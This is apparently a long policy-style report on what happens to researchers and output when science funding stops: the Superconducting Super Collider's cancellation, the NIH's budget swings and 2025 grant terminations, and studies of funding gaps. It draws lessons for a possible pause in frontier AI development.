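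Few graduate students lost work, because the collider was too far from producing data to be much use for a thesis. The prospect of fewer jobs discouraged them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*. Thin evidence suggests that the discouragement lasted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of lawsuits against CERN's later collider, quotes a particle physicist who said a decade after the cancellation that graduate students were "staying away in droves". In a 2001 survey of young physicists described in *Young Physicists' Forum*, fewer than 20 percent thought the field was keeping enough people, but one survey can't show whether that share had fallen since 1993.

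Membership figures are more useful for accelerator physicists, who design and build such machines and have their own division in the American Physical Society. Scientific American reports that between 1993 and 2013 the division lost 361 members and fell from 3.4 to 2.3 percent of the society's membership. The society had about 43,000 members in 1993, so the division shrank by roughly a quarter while the society grew by about a tenth. The loss of the country's largest accelerator project probably explains part of the decline, though much else happened in those twenty years.

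The cancellation came during a shortage of physics jobs, which Kevles describes as beginning around 1990 with defense cuts and a recession. Hundreds of young physicists applied for single faculty posts, Russian physicists were looking for work in the United States as Soviet science collapsed, and some theorists left physics for Wall Street. The cancellation ended the Texas jobs, but the weak market greatly affected how many of those physicists could stay in physics. In a better year, the share who left might have been far smaller.

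A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that Texas keep as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers who understood the magnets and computers, so that somebody could use the equipment later. This would have cost $20 million to $30 million a year, at most 5 percent of the money for the closure. The committee warned that some of the best people were already leaving and that the chance to keep a team would be gone within months. Neither Texas nor the federal government kept one.

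### The money and the work after 1993

Texas had hoped to put another laboratory on the site. The Department of Energy received 30 or 40 ideas and reviewed nine of them in 1994, but had no money for them. The plan that came closest to success was a proton-beam cancer treatment center, for which the closure fund held $65 million. In May 1995 the state legislature refused to pay the center's running costs and ordered the sale of the state's property at the site. Schools received about $2 million worth of equipment, mostly furniture, office equipment and portable buildings. A businessman bought the site in 2006 to store data but died six months later, and a chemical manufacturer took it over in 2012.

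Some physicists in other fields had opposed the SSC because they expected it to take their money, but they gained nothing from its cancellation, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*. Funding for the rest of particle physics stayed about level after inflation. Kamon, Lopez and colleagues, in *A Vision for High Energy Physics*, put the field's ordinary federal funding at about $650 million a year in early 1994 and expected a 4 percent cut. The Department of Energy's program received $646.9 million in fiscal 1995 and $667 million in 1996, according to AIP's *Perspective* (1996). An expert panel had recommended a supplement of $150 million over three years to help the field recover, but AIP later reported that the field had not received it.

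The SSC's budget was separate from these figures. Its $640 million would have nearly doubled federal spending on particle physics in 1994, so the cancellation cut the field's expected funding about in half without cutting its existing laboratories. Budgets for two or three years are weak evidence of research output, such as doctorates or papers.

American particle physicists soon turned to CERN, which was planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 14 TeV machine, for a 17-mile tunnel it already had. In December 1997, after four years of negotiation, the United States agreed to supply $531 million in components and services. The terms, described in Physics Today's *Four Years after SSC's Demise, US Reaches Agreement on 'Unprecedented' Collaboration* (1998), were good for the United States. Its contribution was capped, and for about a tenth of the total cost, roughly a quarter of its experimental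 particle physicists would be able to use the machine. Joe Barton, the congressman for Waxahachie, had threatened to block the deal because Europe had not helped to pay for the SSC.

Most of the people did not have to follow the work abroad. The Department of Energy meant to spend as much of the money as it could in the United States, and physicists could build detector parts and analyze data at home. Ryszard Stroynowski, who had moved from California to Southern Methodist University in Dallas for the SSC, stayed there and led the design of a major component of ATLAS, one of the LHC's two largest detectors. *LHC Milestones*, a later CERN timeline, gives the number of American physicists using the laboratory as about 750.

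The United States also helped CERN, its former rival, plan to finish the LHC sooner. CERN had planned to complete the collider in two stages by 2008. Contributions from outside its membership, the largest of them American, let it plan for a single stage by 2005, as Physics Today reported. Delays then erased the three-year gain. The first beams circulated in September 2008, and dozens of magnets failed the same month. On July 4, 2012, CERN announced that it had found the Higgs boson.

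### Would Texas have found it sooner?

Many American physicists believe that the SSC would have found the Higgs boson years before CERN did in 2012. Scientific American wrote that the collider would already have made the discovery if all had gone to plan, and the Dallas Observer wrote that it would have come "10, even 15 years earlier". Fifteen years earlier would have been 1997, but even the original schedule had the machine finished only in 1999. Ten years earlier would have been 2002, which was possible only if the project had kept to that schedule, and by 1993 the government had already moved completion to 2003.

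A rough calculation shows how much depends on the schedule. CERN needed almost four years to get from the first beams to the discovery. If Texas had also needed four, the dates would have been:

| Assumption about the SSC | Machine ready | Higgs boson found | Years before CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule holds | 1999 | 2003 | 9 |
| 1993 schedule holds | 2003 | 2007 | 5 |
| Three more years of delay, as at the LHC | 2006 | 2010 | 2 |
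| Spending stays at $640 million a year | 2007 | 2011 | 1 |

The last row follows from the cost. In 1993 the project still needed about $9 billion, which would have taken about 14 years to provide at the rate Congress had planned for fiscal 1994. To pay faster, Congress would have had to spend more each year on this one machine than on the rest of particle physics. Most House members wanted to spend nothing on the collider at the time.

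Four years may be too long an estimate for the search itself, since CERN lost time to repairs and ran its machine at about half the intended energy. But the SSC would have had only a tenth of the LHC's design collision rate. John Gunion of the University of California, Davis, estimated for Scientific American that the SSC's higher energy would have made up for most of this, so it would have produced about half as many Higgs bosons as the LHC, still enough to find the particle. If Congress had kept funding the SSC and its 10,000 magnets had worked, the most reasonable guess seems to be that it would have found the Higgs two to five years before CERN did.

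Riordan puts the mistake earlier, in the 1980s, when American physicists chose a 40 TeV machine that was too big for them to manage or defend. He thinks a 20 TeV collider, or a billion-dollar extension of existing facilities, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson long before 2012. He concedes that the Fermilab collider proposed in 1983 probably had too low a collision rate, and relies instead on a 6 TeV design from 1988. Still, the Higgs boson turned out to be light enough for a much smaller machine than the SSC to find, though nobody could have known that when physicists chose the SSC's energy.

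The search for heavier particles is still delayed. No accelerator has exceeded the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, and CERN plans to run an improved LHC until the mid to late 2030s. *The Quest for Understanding* (2024) proposes building an upgraded SSC with modern magnets. The delay is already more than twenty years, counted from the SSC's planned completion in 2003, though nobody knows whether there is anything to find at these energies.

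### One machine and one rival

Physicists could not use the fifth of the collider that had been built, and almost everything the project had bought was useless for other purposes. Frontier AI also depends on a few very large and expensive facilities, but their equipment is much easier to use for other work. A company can save a partly trained model, use its chips to serve customers, and resume training later. A pause of a few months would therefore waste far less equipment than the cancellation did.

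The loss of the staff is a more worrying precedent. The Texas team took years to assemble but dispersed in less than two, and the best people left early because they had the most offers. A company that kept paying its researchers through a pause would avoid most of this loss, and judging by the National Research Council's figures, keeping a core team appears to cost little compared with the project it serves. The risk of losing staff is greater if researchers doubt that the work will resume, as the physicists in Texas had good reason to.

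American physicists could also take their work to CERN, which had a tunnel and a plan for a new collider, wanted American money and skills, and published its results openly. An American AI company that stopped work would have rivals at a similar stage too, but they would be unlikely to share their best models in return for a tenth of the development cost.

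## The rise and fall of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the largest public funder of research in the world. Its budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, then lost purchasing power for about a decade. In 2025 the agency abruptly canceled more than two thousand grants. Because the NIH supports tens of thousands of grants at a time, researchers can compare scientists who won funding with those who barely missed it, which they could not do for a single project like the Superconducting Super Collider. The evidence on the effects of the overall budget is weaker, because the budget rose and fell for all scientists at once.

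According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, the NIH grant program began after the Second World War, when the agency took over 46 leftover wartime contracts for medical research. The NIH told the man it hired to run them that he would never have to work more than two hours a day. By 1965 the agency's budget was $959 million a year.

More than 80 percent of the money now goes to outside researchers, mostly at universities and hospitals. The main grant, the R01, pays for one scientist's project and for the graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorate) who do most of the hands-on work. Scientists choose their own topics. Panels of other scientists score the applications, and the agency funds the best ones until the money runs out. A first R01 lets a young scientist run a laboratory, and universities often expect the scientist to renew it before they grant tenure.

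### The doubling and the decline

In 1998 a coalition of both parties in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and President Bush completed the increase. The budget went from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Growth then fell to 3 percent in 2004 and to about zero in 2006 and 2007, while costs kept rising. By 2007 the budget bought 10.9 percent less research than at its peak.

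Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, give the fullest account of what followed. They write that the decline undid much of the doubling, which is an exaggeration. A rise of 66 percent followed by a fall of 10.9 percent leaves a budget 48 percent larger than it was in 1998. The number of grants is a better reason for alarm. These are their figures for the R01 and equivalent grants:

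| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate, first-time applicants | Success rate, previously funded applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 22.7% | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 14.7% | 23.6% |

The NIH made fewer awards in 2006 than in 1998, even though its budget was much larger. One reason is that the average award for a new project rose from $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

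The overall success rate fell from 30 to 21 percent in three years. Awards dropped by 19 percent over that time and applications rose by 18 percent, so the two changes contributed about equally. Jeremy Berg, who ran one of the NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, finds in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026) that the success rate for a broader class of grants has stayed near 20 percent ever since, even though Congress has raised the budget steadily since 2016 and its real value is almost back to the 2003 level. The boom left more scientists competing for the money, and that competition has continued as the budget has recovered.

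In March 2013, during the long decline, automatic spending cuts took about 5 percent from the NIH budget. Congress had set up these cuts in 2011 in case it failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The NIH made about 700 fewer new awards that year, and the success rate for grant applications fell from just under 18 percent to just under 17. The cut hit every field at the same time and followed ten years of shrinking budgets, so its separate effect on research output is very hard to measure.

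### Why a flat budget felt like a cut

A crisis began almost immediately in 2004, even though Congress did not cut the NIH's budget. This happened partly because the agency commits to each grant for several years and usually pays it in yearly installments. Suppose all grants last four years and the agency spends $400 million a year, $100 million of it on new grants. One year, Congress adds $40 million. Older grants still take $300 million, which leaves $140 million for new ones. The next year, Congress keeps the budget at $440 million, but older grants now take $340 million, which leaves only $100 million for new ones. Spending on new grants has fallen by 29 percent even though the total budget stayed the same.

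A similar thing happens to people. Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for investment in factories and machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

K is the number of working scientists, I is the number of newly trained ones who join, and δ is the share who retire or leave each year. If a field of 1,000 scientists loses 5 percent a year, it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 100 scientists a year for five years, it needs 170 recruits in the fifth year. When the growth stops, it has 1,500 scientists and needs only 75 recruits a year. The field is 50 percent larger than when it started, but more than half of the young people who expected to join it cannot.

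While the NIH budget was doubling, medical schools built laboratories and hired scientists whose salaries depended on winning grants. The number of postdocs rose quickly, many of them from abroad, but the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, the postdocs were all competing for the same few openings.

Scientists then made the competition worse by applying more often, since those whose laboratories might close had good reason to apply again. Successful applicants for new projects needed 1.7 submissions on average in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Over the same period, the share who succeeded at the first attempt fell from about half to 28 percent. Each further attempt could delay a project by about a year, and the extra applications also took up the time of the scientists who reviewed them.

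Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that young researchers bore much of the harm, but their grant figures support this less clearly than they suggest. Between 2003 and 2006, awards to first-time applicants fell by 20 percent and awards to previously funded scientists fell by 18 percent. The success rate of previously funded scientists fell by a third, slightly more than that of first-time applicants. These figures probably leave out the people who lost most, because postdocs rarely apply for an R01. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of those added in the 2000s to get a position in academic research.

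This imbalance existed before the doubling, but the boom and its end made it worse. The life sciences had about one postdoc for every two tenured professors in 1987, and about three for every four by 1999, when the doubling had barely started. The average age of scientists winning their first R01 had also been rising since the 1970s, and reached 42.9 in 2005.

Frontier AI companies have been growing much faster than the NIH ever did. The model implies that a pause would hurt people training for AI research even if no company laid anyone off, because a company that stops growing needs few new hires.

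Nobody knows how much research the decline prevented, and it is unclear even how much the doubling had added. American biomedical publications grew steadily after 1999 but did not speed up, and their share of all American science articles did not rise from 1995 to 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen warn that these trends prove little without knowing what would have happened otherwise. They also think the same money would have produced more science if it had arrived gradually, because building five new laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one.

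### Losing one grant

The best evidence on what happens to scientists who are denied a grant comes from a 2007 study by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, which Freeman and Van Reenen cite. Jacob and Lefgren compared NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000 who scored just well enough to win with those who just missed, a method called regression discontinuity. The difference between two such scores is mostly luck, so the two groups should be about equally able, and any later gap between them is probably the effect of the grant.

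A research grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. A postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one more, but this was a 20 percent increase because younger scientists publish less. Jacob and Lefgren suggest these effects were small because most scientists who are denied a grant find other money. Some win on the next attempt, and others turn to a foundation or another agency.

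The study measures what happens when one scientist misses out on a grant and the rest of the field carries on as usual, so it does not support the conclusion that a cut of 10 or 20 percent would reduce research very little. Suppose ten scientists who missed an NIH grant win money from a foundation instead. They keep publishing, and the study correctly finds that they lost almost nothing. But the foundation's budget is fixed too, so ten other scientists go without its money. The field has lost ten grants, and a comparison of winners and losers at the NIH would not detect that loss.

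When the whole field loses money, other funders are also much too small to make up the loss. According to ProPublica's *Science Shattered*, the NIH provides more than 80 percent of the world's grant money for biomedical research. No foundation could replace a large part of that. A large cut would also reach scientists whose applications scored far above the funding line, and the study provides little evidence about them. Everyone in the study, whether or not they won a grant, could also use the methods, data and software that other NIH grants had paid for.

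The same distinction matters for an AI pause. If only one company stopped training models, its researchers could move to a rival and might each lose only a few months of work. They couldn't do that if every company stopped, so evidence from a single company's pause would greatly understate the effect of a general one.

### Replaying history with a smaller budget

Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2025) approached the question of the whole field from another direction. They asked which drugs depended on research that the NIH would not have funded if its budget had been 40 percent smaller. They used the agency's own records of how reviewers had ranked the grants it made from 1980 to 2007, and marked the bottom 40 percent as "at-risk". They then searched the patents of new drugs for links to those grants. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create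 life-changing medicines* gives the results for the 557 small-molecule drugs, mostly pills, that American regulators approved from 2000 to 2023:

| Link between a drug's patents and the NIH | Share of the 557 drugs |
|---|---|
| Cite at least one NIH-funded publication | 59.4% |
| Cite at least one publication from an at-risk grant | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 11.7% |
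| Acknowledge direct NIH support | 7.1% (40 drugs) |
| Acknowledge direct support from an at-risk grant | 2.5% (14 drugs) |

The main result, 51.4 percent, is easy to overinterpret. Patents cite papers for many reasons, and Azoulay and colleagues say that a citation does not mean the drug could never have existed without the cited work. The share is also high partly because a drug's patents usually cite several papers. If each cited NIH paper has a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, a drug that cites four of them has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of citing at least one at-risk paper. The actual share among drugs that cite any NIH research is also about 87 percent. The stricter figure of 11.7 percent is probably closer to the share of drugs that relied heavily on at-risk research.

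The replay also doesn't account for how funders might have reacted to the smaller budget. The NIH might have made smaller grants to the same number of scientists, or another funder might have paid for the best of the rejected projects. Somebody else would have made some of the discoveries a few years later, so the cut would only have delayed them.

The links may also understate the damage, because the replay leaves out vaccines and other large-molecule medicines, grants made after 2007, and NIH research that led to a drug indirectly, through other research. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy reports that he and his colleagues found no sign that drugs linked to at-risk grants were worse than the others.

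According to Brookings' *NIH funding and local employment*, the Congressional Budget Office expects a 10 percent cut in the NIH budget to reduce the number of new drugs by 4.5 percent. If the effect is proportional, a 40 percent cut would reduce the number by 18 percent, which lies between the strict and loose measures of the replay. The true figure could be higher, since some projects that would survive a small cut would not survive a large one.

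### The terminations of 2025

In 2025 the White House proposed a cut of this size, asking Congress to reduce the NIH budget from $48 billion to $27.5 billion for fiscal 2026, a fall of 43 percent. Congress refused and gave the agency $47.2 billion, according to *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). But by then the administration had already withdrawn money from grants funded by earlier budgets.

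The NIH terminated 2,291 active grants between late February and August 2025, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). These grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which $2.45 billion was unspent. The agency froze another 1,534 grants. Between 2012 and January 2025, it had ended fewer than six grants midstream, according to a Supreme Court dissent quoted in a Congressional Research Service report (2025, since updated).

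The administration said it was targeting subjects that conflicted with its priorities, such as diversity programs. About half of the terminated grants were at Harvard (637) or in the University of California system (485). Sean Eddy, a Harvard biologist whose software for comparing DNA and protein sequences is used around the world, received a letter saying that his work had no value to the taxpayer.

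Full professors held 1,044 of the terminated grants and about 70 percent of the canceled money, calculated from Oliveira and colleagues' figures. Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 630 grants but only about 4 percent of the money. Women led 46 percent of the projects. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers. They may be right, but their data can't show it because they did not compare the terminated grants with all the grants the NIH was funding. The trainees' losses were larger than 4 percent, because professors' grants also pay the wages of postdocs and students in their laboratories.

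The NIH later restored much of the money. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH grant funding chaos rattles academic medicine* reports that federal judges in two cases ordered the agency in June 2025 to restore hundreds of grants. As of April 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 1,392 terminated grants with $539 million unspent. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, which is uncertain, the NIH had reinstated about two-fifths of the grants and nearly four-fifths of the money.

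Reinstating a grant does not always restart the research, especially research involving patients. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, 91 of the canceled grants had supported 113 ongoing clinical trials. A trial that stops treating patients for several months may be impossible to resume, because the gap can make the comparison between treatments unreliable.

### Full budgets and fewer grants

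The NIH spent its whole grant budget in both 2025 and 2026, but on fewer grants. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) counts about 64,000 awards in fiscal 2024, just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. One cause is that the agency began to pay for many more projects in full at the start instead of year by year. In the earlier example, an agency with $100 million for new grants could start four times as many projects by paying only the first year of each. Paying in full at the start therefore reduces the number of new grants at first, but frees money in later years, when those projects need no further payments. A spokesman for the health department told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the practice would make funding more stable, especially for younger researchers. Congress limited these upfront payments in 2026 to the amount spent that way in 2025.

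By contrast, new and renewed awards, which scientists compete for, fell by 19 percent in 2025. After a government shutdown that autumn, they were 54 percent below the 2024 level at the end of March 2026. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* quotes Berg, who was tracking the awards, telling NPR that there was "a lot of science that isn't gonna get done". By the end of September, however, the agency had made 15,680 competitive awards, only 2 percent fewer than in 2024.

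Newcomers did better than after the doubling. *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2026 the agency gave R01 or equivalent grants to 1,648 early-career researchers, the most it has recorded and 25 percent above the average of the previous ten years. This is the agency's own figure, and it covers only people who already had a post they could apply from. Still, it shows that a funder can protect newcomers during a disruption if it decides to, as the NIH tried to do on a small scale in 2006.

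There are few counts of people who lost their jobs or left. Columbia University laid off nearly 180 staff in May 2025 whose pay had come at least partly from canceled federal grants. Medical schools have reported smaller staffs and fewer graduate students, but the AAMC's review gives no totals. Brookings estimated, using a simulation, that the proposed 43 percent cut would eliminate 300,000 jobs in the places that receive NIH money. That cut never happened, and some of those people would have found work elsewhere.

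Scientists in the United States sent 32 percent more applications for posts abroad through the journal *Nature*'s job board in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. The number who left was probably far smaller, since applying takes much less commitment than moving. Most of the terminations had not yet happened, so the applications reflect fear of losses more than actual losses.

The effect on research output is still unknown. Papers often appear years after the grant that paid for them, and much of what scientists published in 2026 came from work they did before the terminations. Oliveira and colleagues estimated the lost economic output at about $6.3 billion by multiplying the canceled money by a standard factor rather than measuring the loss. A proper estimate would compare laboratories that lost their grants with similar ones that didn't, over several years. The terminations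 may suit that kind of study because the administration chose many of the grants to cancel by subject or university rather than scientific quality.

A short interruption in funding can do lasting damage to a laboratory. Eddy had more than a dozen people working for him when the letter came, and a year later almost all were gone. He was 60, thought the loss had set the laboratory back a decade, and did not expect to make up the time. By the spring of 2026 Congress had restored much of the agency's money, but Eddy had given up hope of getting his grant back.

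## Interrupted grants and shrinking federal programs

Eddy's laboratory is only one case, so it can't show how often a lost grant breaks up a team. Two studies come much closer. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines laboratories whose NIH money arrived late, and *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines researchers whose narrow federal program suddenly shrank. Both follow thousands of researchers through payroll and tax records and use difference-in-differences to compare those whose money stopped with similar people whose money kept coming. Their evidence on individual researchers is much stronger than anything from the AI winters or the Texas collider.

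### A renewal that arrives late

An R01 grant usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist must compete for a renewal. Even a scientist who wins may have to wait for the money, because Congress often passes the federal budget months late and the NIH delays some awards until it knows what it can spend. A scientist whose first application fails also loses time revising it. Among R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018, about a fifth had a gap in funding of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

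Tham and colleagues looked only at grants that the NIH did renew, which answers the objection that laboratories lose money because their work is poor. They used payment records from 33 research universities to find everyone a laboratory had paid in the year before its grant expired, and linked them to American tax and employment records. The main sample was 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had only one R01. About a fifth were faculty and nearly a third were trainees (graduate students and postdocs). The rest included technicians, staff scientists and undergraduates.

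The comparison group worked in laboratories whose single grant expired in the same year but was renewed without a gap. Employment in the two groups had moved in parallel for the five years before the grants expired. The interrupted laboratories had published more, about 12 papers a year against 9, so the delays do not seem to have mainly affected weaker laboratories.

After a gap in funding, people in the interrupted laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no earnings in the United States. Tham and colleagues call this a 40 percent increase, but they use an unusual base, the rise over time in the comparison group. The share of that group without American earnings rose from 4.2 percent just before the grant expired to 12.3 percent five years later, as contracts ended and students graduated. Three points is nearly 40 percent of that eight-point rise and about a quarter of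 the 12.3 percent.

The effect appeared in the year of the gap and stayed near 3 points for five years, although the estimates for the last three years are imprecise. Employment at universities fell by 5 points at once, but the difference from the comparison group had disappeared two years later because people in that group were leaving too. Many people left sooner because of the interruption but would have left anyway.

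### Where the missing people went

A postdoc without a job and one who has moved to Germany look the same in American tax records, so Tham and colleagues searched for the missing people in the 2020 census, which is meant to count everyone living in the country. About half of the people pushed out of American employment by the funding gaps were absent from the census and had apparently left the country for good. Among trainees, the share was about 70 percent. One census can't establish that a move is permanent, but most of the grants had expired years before.

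The chance of having no American earnings rose by 3.5 percentage points for people born in the United States and by 1.8 points for immigrants, though the true effect for immigrants could easily be zero. Tham and colleagues suggest that visas explain the difference, because many foreign researchers need a job to stay in the country, and universities can offer visas that companies can't. Nearly all the immigrants who stopped working in the United States left the country, while about 70 percent of the Americans who stopped were still living there in 2020.

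Tham and colleagues calculate that 87 percent of the people who disappeared from American employment, and 96 percent of the trainees among them, had no papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in a given year. They conclude that most were contributing less to science. But most people who work in laboratories publish nothing in most years, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. In Babina and colleagues' data, fewer than 10 percent of researchers had a PubMed paper in an average year. Some of the missing people may also have moved to a field that PubMed doesn't cover.

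The people who stayed earned less. Tham and colleagues measured this for the 3,400 who had American earnings in every year after the grant expired. Their pay was on average about 20 percent lower than that of the comparison group, and the gap grew from 15 percent after one year to 38 percent after five. They were more likely than the comparison group to start a new university job, but no more likely to start one in industry. These are the estimates by type of job, averaged over five years:

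| Group in single-grant laboratories | Rise in the chance of no US earnings | Earnings of those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.3 points (could be zero) | 5% lower (could be zero) |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 points | 20% lower |
| Other staff and undergraduates | 2.6 points | 34% lower |

Professors usually have long-term contracts, while a postdoc's job often lasts only as long as the grant. The harm therefore fell mostly on people with the least secure jobs, including trainees who would otherwise have become the next generation of scientists.

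Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no American earnings by 4.5 percentage points, but longer gaps raised it by only 1.1 points. This is puzzling because if people left when the money ran out, longer gaps should have done at least as much harm. Tham and colleagues take the result to mean that universities can't cover even a short gap. It could also be chance, since the margins of error are wide. Or people may leave because they doubt the money will come, before anyone knows how long the gap will be. One laboratory head told the researchers that a union contract required six months' warning to staff if funding was not secure. Another lost a technician who had taken a new job by the time the money arrived.

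The gaps explain about 5 percent of the cases in the sample in which people had no American earnings. That is a lot for a single paperwork delay, but most people who leave American science do so for other reasons.

### A second grant as a reserve

Tham and colleagues also followed 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories that had at least two R01 grants. When one of a laboratory's grants arrived late, its workers' employment did not measurably change.

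*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) tracks laboratories' monthly spending. Over the 16 months around the end of a grant, laboratories with one R01 grant and a gap in funding spent 52 percent less than similar laboratories without a gap. In the worst month they spent 96 percent less, and they needed about nine months after the grant expired to catch up. Most of the fall was in payments to employees. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending steady, since they could move salaries from one grant to another. Universities sometimes provide money to bridge a gap, but an administrator told Tham that it was harder to get for salaries than for other costs.

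The reserve may not be the only reason these laboratories did better. They were about twice as large, had more than twice as much NIH money and published more, so their heads may also have been better at finding other work for their staff. Tham and colleagues estimate that even in these laboratories, people who stayed in American jobs earned about 17 percent less than their comparison group five years after a gap, though the average loss over the whole period was about 6 percent.

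Giving laboratories a reserve also means the NIH can fund fewer of them. If it spread its money over more laboratories, though, more of them would depend on a single grant, and a late payment would put more people out of work.

Tham also tried to measure the effect on research output, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether interrupted laboratories published less. Babina and colleagues studied larger cuts and have better evidence on this.

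### When a federal program shrinks

The American government divides its research money into hundreds of narrow programs, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research". Babina and colleagues counted a program as shocked if its total funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year, later returned to its old level, and had not changed by more than 30 percent in either of the two years before the fall. They found 61 such programs and compared them with 210 that never had a 40 percent fall. The average shocked program lost about half its funding and recovered in less than three years.

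The researchers worked at 22 universities, including Princeton, Michigan and Hawaii, and the data run from 2001 to 2017. A person counted as affected if more than half of their funding had come from a program that was about to shrink. This gave 1,300 affected people and 16,700 in the comparison group. In simplified form, the estimate comes from this equation:

outcome = β × (1 after the shock, otherwise 0) + lead scientist + university, department and year + chance

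β is the effect of the shock. The second term accounts for lasting differences in how much scientists produce. The third controls for anything that happened to a whole department in a given year, such as moving into a new building. The equation in effect compares a biologist whose program shrank with colleagues in the same department whose programs did not.

The programs recovered, but the researchers who depended on them did not fully share in the recovery. Their own spending from federal grants fell by 28 percent on average and stayed lower for years. Scientists who needed a new grant in the bad year suffered most, while those who had won one within the previous two years lost much less. These were the effects on research output:

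| Per researcher, per year | Usual level | Change after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.30 | 15% fewer |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | about doubled |
| Chance of joining a new high-tech company | 0.23% | 80% lower |

Faculty accounted for the entire fall in papers. Papers on basic research fell by 26 percent, and highly cited papers fell more than others. The overall fall was about twice the 7 percent that Jacob and Lefgren found for scientists who narrowly missed one NIH grant. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but a larger loss makes sense when a whole program shrinks, because its scientists compete with one another for the remaining money.

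Babina and colleagues describe the third outcome as founding a start-up, but they measured whether a person worked at a high-tech company in its first year, so it includes early employees. This result and the one on patents are both based on very few events. About three of the 1,300 affected people (0.23 percent) would normally have joined a new high-tech company each year, and the funding cut would have reduced that to about one. The number who invented something patented would have risen from about three a year to six. The estimates are statistically significant, but the 80 percent figure is much less certain than it sounds.

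Affected researchers also became about 30 percent less likely to work at a university. Babina and colleagues found no significant change in their pay, whereas Tham and colleagues found a large loss after a much shorter interruption. Both studies used tax records, so the difference in pay results probably comes from the groups they followed. Tham and colleagues studied people in laboratories that had no other major grant, and so had the least protection when funding lapsed.

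### Why papers fell while patents rose

Patents rose partly because researchers replaced some of the lost federal money with other funding. Federal grants supplied about 80 percent of the average researcher's funding, so a 28 percent fall in those grants would by itself have reduced the total by about 22 percent. The measured fall was 14 percent, so other funding replaced, very roughly, a third of the loss. Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields where companies and other private funders already paid for some research. Across all fields it rose by 15 percent, which could be chance.

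Babina and colleagues considered three ways in which less federal money and more private money could change what researchers produce:

| Explanation | New companies | Patents | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers have less money | fall | fall | fall |
| Private funders want more applied work | rise | rise | fall |
| Private funders want to own the results | fall | rise | fall |
| What happened | fell | rose | fell |

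Only the third explanation fits all the results. Federal grants usually leave universities and researchers free to publish what they find or start a company with it. Two Stanford students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, developed the method behind Google's search engine on a federal grant, and the government claimed no rights to it. Companies that fund research normally require a contract. Babina and colleagues reprint one between a New York University medical center and an unnamed company, under which the company owns the results and the university must keep them confidential.

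The patents offer some direct evidence of this. After a shock, researchers produced more than twice as many patents owned by private firms. In over 40 percent of cases where a firm owned a university researcher's patent, that firm had funded the researcher. If the match were random, the figure would be 1.6 percent. The extra patents had fewer citations and influenced a narrower range of later inventions.

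But patents owned by firms made up only about an eighth of the increase. Universities or the researchers themselves owned most of the rest, though companies may have had a right to license some of them. Researchers who lost federal money may have chosen work that companies would pay for, and patented more of it. Babina and colleagues accept that several mechanisms could be operating at once. Their data clearly show that the mix of research moved from open publication toward private use, but the cause is less clear.

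### Were the cuts accidental?

Babina and colleagues open their study with DARPA's cut to university computer science funding, which fell from $214 million to $123 million (43 percent) by 2004. One of the government's reasons was that companies were already paying for more university research. They use this cut as an illustration. It would be poor evidence on its own, because private funding and patents would probably have risen anyway in a field companies were already moving into.

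The cuts behind their estimates look much more accidental. In slides from 2022, Babina and colleagues quote a deputy director of the NIH saying that Congress might ask for more research on Alzheimer's disease, which would leave less money for hip fractures, though nobody had decided that hip fractures mattered less. The Department of Agriculture's program for animal health research went from $5 million to nothing in one budget and received $3 million the next year. The budget did list it among "lower priority" programs, so the cut was not entirely due to chance, but a real loss of faith in the field would probably have lasted longer than a year.

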